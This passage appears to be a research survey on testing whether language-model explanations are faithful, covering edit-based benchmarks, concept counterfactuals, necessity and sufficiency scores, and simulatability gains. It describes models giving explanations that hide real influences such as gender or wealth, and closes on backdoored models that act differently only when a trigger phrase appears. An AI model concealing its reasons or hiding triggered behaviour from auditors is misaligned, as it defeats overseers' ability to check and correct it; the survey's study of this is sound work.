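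Zaman and Srivastava's check on their edits raises a similar doubt. They confirm that an edit worked by comparing the *perplexity* of explanations, a measure of how improbable a text is under a model, and they expect the edited model to assign the faithful explanation a higher probability. On fact-checking it nearly always did, so a test that picked the more probable explanation would score almost perfectly on that task. But models also assign high probability to plausible explanations, whether or not they are faithful.

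### When the conditions change

The filler test's lead depends heavily on the set-up. These are its diagnosticity scores in the main experiment and in the follow-ups, all with the standard row of dots:

| Model and set-up | Fact-checking | Analogy | Counting | Multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, main experiment | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, main experiment | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
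| Qwen2.5-7B, edited with MEMIT | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.50 | not tested |
| Qwen2.5-7B, model-written explanations | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.58 | 0.93 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 0.54 | 0.22 | 0.90 | 0.68 |

With MEMIT, the filler test did no better than chance on fact-checking or counting. Every other chain-of-thought test also scored slightly below 0.5 on fact-checking, while CC-SHAP reached 0.58 on counting. The low scores may be due to MEMIT's edits being less successful. The tests may also work mainly when the new fact is in the prompt, where the explanation can visibly match or contradict it. If so, the main results are weak evidence of how the tests perform in ordinary use, where a model's knowledge is in its weights.

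The filler test also falls to chance when Qwen writes its own explanations, the kind people want to test. Paraphrasing scores highest there, with 0.60 on fact-checking and 0.67 on the multi-hop questions. These pairs are harder to interpret, though. If neither explanation mentions the edited fact, the two may be equally faithful, and a score of 0.5 would then be correct.

Larger models show no consistent trend. The most striking change, the fall from 0.93 to 0.22 on the analogy task, probably has more to do with the task than with faithfulness. In fact-checking, either explanation can be the faithful one, depending on which model the researchers test. In the analogy task, "Paris is a city in France" holds in both models, so the faithful explanation is always about cities and the unfaithful one about capitals. Any general bias toward sentences about capitals will therefore make a test get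 nearly every pair wrong, while a bias toward sentences about cities will make it get nearly every pair right. CC-SHAP's lowest and highest scores, 0.32 for Qwen and 0.94 for Gemma, both come from this task.

The analogy edits also often failed the perplexity check. Zaman and Srivastava suggest this is because the edits conflict with very widely known facts. The check may also be unfair here, because "The capital of France is Paris" is so common that a model might assign it a higher probability even after a successful edit.

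A score far below 0.5 is informative because reversing the test's verdicts would make it a good test. On counting, paraphrasing scored 0.12 with the 32-billion-parameter model and 0.14 with the 72-billion-parameter one, so its reversed verdicts would be very accurate. The model probably relies more on the faithful explanation, so even a harmless rewording of it lowers the answer's probability more, and paraphrasing counts that drop against the explanation. Across the three model sizes and four tasks, the published scores for paraphrasing and adding mistakes have a correlation of about −0.76, similar to the near mirror image in Parcalabescu and Frank's results.

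### Is the faithful explanation really faithful?

The method works only if the edited fact is the reason for the answer. Two examples in the appendix suggest that this isn't always true.

In one example, the prompt states that the baseball player Satchel Paige professionally plays hurling, and the question is whether he plays baseball. With the explanation "Satchel Paige professionally plays the sport hurling, not baseball", the model gives "No" a probability of 0.96. Early answering cuts the explanation to "Satchel Paige profess", and the probability falls to 0.05. The statement about hurling is still in the prompt, but it evidently isn't enough by itself to make the model answer "No". Stopping in the middle of a word may also have lowered the probability.

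In the other example, the question is whether *The Hunger Games* was P. G. Wodehouse's favourite book. The explanation is that he died before it was published, which supports "no", yet the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.59. That explanation can't be what made the model prefer "yes", so it isn't a faithful account of the answer. In the paraphrasing test, a smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B, rewords the explanation. It also adds that the answer is "No", and the probability of "yes" drops to 0.36. The test attributes this drop to the original explanation, but the added answer probably caused it.

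Two examples can't show how common such cases are. Zaman and Srivastava could reduce the problem by keeping only the questions where the edited model gives the expected answer without an explanation and the unedited model gives a different answer.

### How far the result reaches

The comparison with CC-SHAP is also less fair than it looks. Zaman and Srivastava keep the edited facts fixed in the prompt and exclude them from every operation when they calculate the scores. This doesn't affect the filler test, which only changes the explanation. But CC-SHAP works by hiding parts of the input, and the sentence "Berlin is the capital of France" should have the most influence on the Berlin model's answer. If CC-SHAP never hides that sentence, it can only compare how the model used the words of the question. MEMIT doesn't solve this, because it puts the fact in the weights, and CC-SHAP only measures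 the influence of input tokens.

CC-SHAP did poorly on this benchmark, but that is weak evidence against internal causal measures, since CC-SHAP isn't one. Zaman and Srivastava didn't test activation patching or unlearning, and no benchmark yet seems to have scored either method on pairs of explanations like these.

Unlearning would be an obvious method to test this way. If a model answers "No" because MEMIT has made it treat Berlin as the capital, unlearning "Berlin is the capital of France" should change the answer, but unlearning "London is the capital of France" should not. ICE wouldn't work for this experiment because it puts the fact in the prompt, where the model could still read it after unlearning it.

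Later benchmarks mostly rely on human labels instead of edits. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) has expert labels marking over 1,000 chains of thought from four models as faithful or unfaithful. It compares eleven ways of detecting unfaithful chains, none of which is an internal causal measure.

*Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) adds methods that read activations. It uses four sets of questions from FaithCoT-Bench and the BonaFide benchmark. The scores below are for the model Qwen3 and show *balanced accuracy*, the average of a method's accuracy on faithful chains and on unfaithful ones. Random guessing would score 0.5 on average.

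| Method | BonaFide | AQuA | LogiQA | TruthfulQA | HLE-Bio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| Early answering | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| Classifier on an activation from the middle of the chain | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| Classifier on an activation from the end of the chain | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 |

Perplexity, which would have done well on edited fact-checking, is close to chance everywhere. The classifiers average 0.62 and 0.64, hardly better than early answering at 0.61, although only the classifiers were trained on labelled examples. Their clear advantage is on BonaFide, which uses tasks like those Sun describes, where the output reveals the intermediate steps. Those steps are a better basis for a label than an expert's reading of the text, so the result is encouraging for methods that examine the model's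 internals.

Wang and colleagues' own method averages 0.75. It uses the technique from the study of Claude models to measure how closely activations across the layers and along the chain match the directions for particular words, then trains a classifier on those measurements. But none of these methods changes an activation, so they may be detecting patterns that merely accompany the chains labelled unfaithful.

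Human labels also have problems. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) reanalyses a human-labelled benchmark and reports that metrics fail to detect unfaithful chains of thought when the model's answer is wrong. It also reports that the benchmark's documentation swapped the codes for correct and incorrect answers. The labels were unaffected, but anyone who followed the documentation would have drawn the wrong conclusion about when detection works.

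*Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (September 2026) compares a text-editing test with activation patching on the same items. About three quarters of the written steps passed a strict patching test, in which the patch had to change the answer to one specific alternative. The text-editing test gave a higher figure in every condition, and the gap was largest on the easiest items. The paper concludes that text-editing scores are upper bounds. Tutek and colleagues had concluded nearly the opposite from their unlearning results. The newer study used small Qwen3 models and an artificial fact-lookup task. It also had no independent measure of which steps mattered, so calling the text-editing score an overestimate assumes that the patching score was right.

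Researchers could test the measures independently by training a model to reason in a known way and then checking which measures detect it. *Model organisms*, which are models trained to show a chosen behaviour so that researchers can study it, already serve a similar purpose. *How to train your model organism* (2026) argues that such a model must reliably show the behaviour and remain as capable as the original. It also lists whether earlier studies checked that the model's activations still look natural. *Sleeper Agents* and *Auditing Hidden Objectives* did not report this check. It matters especially for internal measures, because unusual activations left by the training could make the planted reasoning much easier to find than reasoning learned in the ordinary way.

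## The case for output-level tests

Unlearning, activation patching and attribution graphs all need a model's weights or activations, which companies rarely release for their best models. Many models are available only through a text interface, and nobody has the true explanation to compare with the model's own. In *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) therefore ask a model for the kinds of explanation that they can check against its later answers.

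### Explanations that a second conversation can check

In their main example, the researchers ask Llama 2 70B whether the candidate in a résumé is a good fit for a senior software job, and it answers "no". They then ask it to change at most five words of the résumé so that it would answer "yes", and it replaces "Bachelor in Biology" with "BSc in CS". When they submit the edited résumé in a new conversation, where the model can't see the earlier request, it answers "yes", so the explanation passes.

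The other two checks hide words. In *feature attribution*, the model lists the words essential to the task, and the researchers blank them out. In *redaction*, the model blanks them out itself. Either explanation passes if the model can no longer answer, so the prompt offers "unknown" as an option. None of the three checks requires answer probabilities.

The results depended on the model, the task and the kind of explanation. On film reviews, Llama 2 did best with edits, Mistral with lists of words, and Falcon 40B with redactions. Llama 2 70B's lists of words worked only on an entailment task and one set of simple questions. Rewording the prompts barely changed that model's results, so its failures weren't due to the wording of one prompt. Madsen and colleagues conclude that people shouldn't trust self-explanations in general. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations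 of Large Language Models* (2025) has since reused their checks.

Passing the test supports only a narrow claim. The résumé edit shows that a computer science degree would be enough for a "yes", not that the biology degree was the reason for the "no". The model might have rejected the candidate for lack of experience, then let the better degree outweigh it. It could also have produced the edit through skill at the task, without self-knowledge. Madsen and colleagues accept this and would still call the explanation faithful, which makes sense if a faithful explanation only has to be right about what the model would do.

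### Measuring the effect of a concept

These checks can't test explanations written in ordinary sentences, which are the kind people usually want. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, test such explanations by changing whole concepts in the question. In one example, GPT-3.5 chooses between a man and a woman applying for a nursing job, and over 100 trials it prefers the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swap only the candidates' genders, it prefers the other candidate, now the woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cite age, skills and character, but never gender.

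They give each concept two numbers. The *causal effect* is how far the model's answers shift when the concept changes:

$$\text{CE}(x, C) = \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{v \in V} D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(P(Y \mid x_{C \to v}) \,\|\, P(Y \mid x)\bigr).$$

Here $V$ is the set of alternative values for concept $C$, and $x_{C \to v}$ is the question with that concept changed to $v$. $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, which is 0 if they are the same. For the swap in the nursing example it is

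$$0.70 \ln\frac{0.70}{0.26} + 0.30 \ln\frac{0.30}{0.74} \approx 0.42.$$

The second number, the *explanation-implied effect*, is the share of explanations that present the concept as an influence. For gender, this share is 0. Faithfulness is the correlation between the two numbers across the concepts in a question.

A second model, GPT-4o, lists the concepts in each question and writes altered versions that replace or remove a piece of information. The model under test answers each version 50 times, and GPT-4o judges which concepts the explanations present as influencing the answers.

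Fifty answers give only a rough estimate, so Matton and colleagues use a *Bayesian hierarchical model*, which estimates many related quantities together. They group the concepts into categories, such as identity and behaviour, and assume that concepts in the same category have effects of similar size, though perhaps in different directions. If identity matters in most questions, the Bayesian model raises an uncertain low estimate of its effect in one question. They estimate the correlations in a similar way, because a question may have only three or four concepts.

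They used 30 questions from BBQ, a set of ambiguous questions that test for social bias, and 30 from MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions. These are the faithfulness scores, with 90% intervals:

| Model | BBQ | MedQA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

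The oldest model ranks first on both, but the intervals overlap so much that the order may be due to chance. The individual cases are more informative. In one BBQ question, a rich man and a low-income man are helping with a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with the measurements while the rich man checks the oven, and the question is which of them is incompetent. All three models nearly always answer that this can't be determined, and the two GPT models explain that the situation is ambiguous. But when the researchers remove the references to wealth, both GPT models often pick the man asking for help. Those references had made them decline to choose, probably because of safety training, and their explanations didn't mention this.

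The same question shows a weakness of the score. It is a correlation, so it ignores the size of the effects, as cosine similarity does in CaF. Claude scores 0.45 even though all three concepts have an effect of about 0.03, which left hardly any influence to report. GPT-3.5 scores 0.72 even though its explanations almost never mention wealth, which has an effect of 0.28. GPT-4o's low score of −0.34 seems right, because wealth has an effect of 0.64 and the explanations never mention it. (The plain correlation is about −0.50, but the hierarchical model pulls it towards the score for the whole dataset.)

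This measurement is causal even though it doesn't require looking inside the model. A clinical trial can show that a drug works without showing how, and changing one concept at random points in a dataset can likewise show that the concept affects the answers. But the result depends on the edit changing only that concept. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* reports that the method, when applied to other datasets, produced a patient in her thirties who had gone through menopause at 40 or later. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that the method can fail when concepts are correlated.

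### Necessary factors and sufficient ones

Changing one factor at a time misses backup reasons, a problem that has come up for nearly every method so far. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *Necessary or Sufficient?*, a study from the bank BNY, deal with it by measuring each factor in two ways. Let $y$ be the model's original decision, $x_{-f}$ the input with only factor $f$ changed, and $x_{+f}$ the input with $f$ kept and the other changeable information hidden or removed. Over $n$ trials,

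$$\text{necessity}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\bigl(M_t(x_{-f}) \neq y\bigr), \qquad \text{sufficiency}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\bigl(M_t(x_{+f}) = y\bigr),$$

where $M_t$ is the model's decision on trial $t$. If either of two factors would be enough for a decision, both have a necessity of 0 and a sufficiency of 1. If the decision needs both of them, the numbers are usually the other way round.

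In one task, models matched 100 invented clients with financial advisers using 18 facts about each client. In the other, they rated the risk of 100 prompts from 1 to 5. Each time, they also said which three factors had influenced them most, in order. The models were Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, and GPT-5.4 at four levels of reasoning, each of which the study counts as a separate model.

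The models' rankings agreed only partly with the measurements. The average correlations were about 0.35 for both necessity and sufficiency in the adviser task, and 0.43 and 0.58 in the risk task. In about 58% of adviser cases, a factor that the model hadn't named scored higher than the weakest one it had. Noise could explain some of these cases, because each score comes from only three trials, and the highest of 15 rough scores will often beat the lowest of three. In the risk task, where few other factors were available, the figures were 26% for necessity and 9% for sufficiency. But the models in that task cited jailbreak attempts (efforts to get round a model's restrictions) most often, even though harmful requests and requests for illegal advice affected the rating more.

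When the study replaced the passage behind the top-ranked risk with one from a contrasting category, the rating changed about 71% of the time. The study also ran a control that many faithfulness tests lack, replacing the passage with another that expressed the same risk, and the rating still changed 31% of the time. A good part of the measured influence may therefore be sensitivity to wording.

### Predicting the next answer

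People who rely on a model often want to know what it will do in the next case, and simulatability measures how much an explanation helps them predict that. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes *forward simulation*, where an observer predicts the model's answer to the question that the explanation is about, from *counterfactual simulation*, where the observer predicts its answer to a changed version of the question. Sun notes a flaw in forward simulation, which is that the explanation can reveal the answer.

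*A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, by Mayne, Kang and colleagues, uses the counterfactual version. In a summary on the forum LessWrong, they argue that hint tests no longer work on the most advanced models because those models have stopped following the hints. Anthropic dropped its hint test for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers also expect models to do more reasoning without writing it down, so explanations will less often cause the answer. An explanation could still describe the model's reasoning correctly, and they want a test for that.

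In their experiment, a model reads a patient's details, predicts whether the patient has heart disease and explains its answer. Another model, the predictor, sees all this and a second patient who differs in one or two respects. It guesses what the first model would answer for the second patient, once without the explanation and once with it. If $A_{\text{without}}$ and $A_{\text{with}}$ are the predictor's accuracies, the *normalized simulatability gain* is

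$$\text{NSG} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}.$$

For Gemma 3 4B, explanations raised accuracy from 70.4% to 81.2%. That is 10.8 points out of a possible 29.6, so the NSG is 36.5%.

The researchers tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, using five predictors and 7,000 pairs of questions. The pairs came from seven datasets on subjects such as diabetes, income and moral dilemmas. In six of the datasets, both questions in a pair were based on existing records, which avoids unrealistic cases such as patients who could not exist. Every model's explanations helped the predictors, with an NSG between 11% and 36.5%.

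Even with the explanations, the predictors were wrong 18% to 30% of the time, depending on the model. Some of these errors were unavoidable, because a model that answers inconsistently can't be fully predictable. Based on repeated sampling, the highest possible NSG was about 78% for Qwen3-32B and 91% for Gemma 3 27B. Both scored about 35%, so most of the shortfall has another cause.

In 6% to 15% of cases, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. The paper calls these explanations "highly misleading". For example, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it preferred not to take active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve into the men. The count seems to include cases that the predictors would have got wrong anyway, so it probably overstates how often the explanation caused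 the error.

To test whether models have special knowledge of themselves, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. A model's own explanations did better in all five families, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For GPT-5 models, the NSG was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with other models'. Roughly nine tenths of the benefit therefore remained when the explanation came from a model with no access to the internals of the model being explained. The small advantage might come from introspection, but they point out that a model could also have learned facts about its own behaviour during training.

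### What the observer already knows

Madsen and colleagues did not use simulatability because it is hard to ensure that observers rely on the explanation and not on their knowledge of the world. NSG partly corrects for this by subtracting the predictor's accuracy without the explanation, but the score still depends on the predictor. The three weaker predictors gained 11 to 12 points from explanations, and the two stronger ones gained about 5. Gemini 3 Flash was right 79.4% of the time without explanations, about as often as Gemma 3 27B was with them (79.5%), although Gemini's figure comes from fewer pairs.

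Part of the gain may come from correcting the predictors' tendency to expect changes that don't happen. When the model kept the same answer for both questions, predictors without the explanation still expected a change 17% to 39% of the time, compared with 12% to 20% with the explanation. An explanation could reduce these errors by making the original answer sound firm, even if it revealed little about the model's reasons.

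Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, found that explanations also help people predict a model's answers to StrategyQA questions. When two language models did the same task, explanations raised the weaker one's accuracy by about 30 points and the stronger one's by about 15. The gain also depended on how the researchers had altered the questions.

In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence that observers can predict a model's outputs without using its explanations. They had language models predict the outputs of text classifiers. On several datasets, the observers scored above 0.7 when they knew only the task and the names of the classes. The classifier had got half the test items wrong, so an observer that always gave the correct answer would have scored 0.5. To score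 above 0.7, the observers must have made many of the same mistakes as the classifier.

Adding explanations changed little, and their quality hardly seemed to matter. In a task whose classes included dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method described the dentist class with words such as "teeth" and "Dentistry", while another gave "Professor" as a sign against it, yet both scored 0.712. When Poché and colleagues hid the class names to force observers to use the explanations, the best-scoring "explanation" just revealed the hidden names.

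These were explanations of separate classifiers, not self-explanations, so the results don't carry over directly to NSG. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026), which adopts NSG, instructs the predictor to predict the other model's behaviour rather than answer the question itself. Such an instruction may not solve the problem. When Poché and colleagues told observers to simulate the classifier, the observers' scores generally fell.

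The dependence on the observer isn't simply an error, because real users have prior knowledge too. A model's explanations add little for a doctor who can already predict what it will say. But an NSG score therefore describes an explanation together with its reader, not the explanation alone.

### False stories that predict well

An explanation can predict behaviour perfectly and still be wrong about the process, as with Claude's account of carrying the 1. It can also name the wrong factor and still predict well. One dataset in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* is about whether employees will leave their company, and it contains no executives with low salaries. Suppose a model bases its answer on salary, but its explanation cites seniority. If a low-paid entry-level employee is changed to a highly paid executive, both factors predict the same change in the answer. Making the executive poorly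 paid would separate the two factors, but the researchers wanted to avoid such unrealistic inputs. Realistic data make the model's answers easier to interpret, but can make correlated reasons impossible to tell apart.

Good prediction on the tested questions also doesn't guarantee good prediction on others. In a follow-up with Qwen3-32B, the NSG fell as the second question differed from the first in more respects. The NSG also varied a lot by subject, from 43% on diabetes to 6% on moral dilemmas, where Gemma 3 12B's explanations made predictions worse (−30%). On BBQ, the two models tested scored 9% and 3%. These low scores are worrying because people are most likely to object to a model's real reasons on these questions.

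But the evidence doesn't show that models mainly conceal bias. When models predicted a person's income, their explanations were highly misleading more often if the person's education had changed, but not if the person's sex, race or age had. The researchers leave open whether any of their results would hold for a model with an incentive to misreport its reasons.

### What users and auditors need

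A rejected job applicant and a regulator both want to know whether gender affected the decision. Changing the gender in the application and asking the model again answers this directly. If researchers instead found a "gender" feature inside the model, they would still have to check whether it changed the decision.

These tests are also small enough for outsiders to run. Measuring both the necessity and the sufficiency of 18 facts, with three trials per measurement, takes 108 requests to the model per client.

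Madsen and colleagues designed their checks for models that people can reach only through an interface, but tested only models with public weights. They explain that companies keep updating their hosted models, which makes results impossible to reproduce, and that the terms of use could have made them liable for damage to the companies. An auditor who wants to test a hosted model therefore needs a fixed version and permission to publish the results, as well as access to the interface.

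Deliberate deception is harder for an auditor to detect. If a model behaves differently only when a particular phrase appears, tests that never include the phrase will miss that behavior, and the model's explanations may still predict every tested answer. Searching the model's internals might find such a trigger, though no current method guarantees it. For most commercial models, the company that built the model controls who can access its internals.
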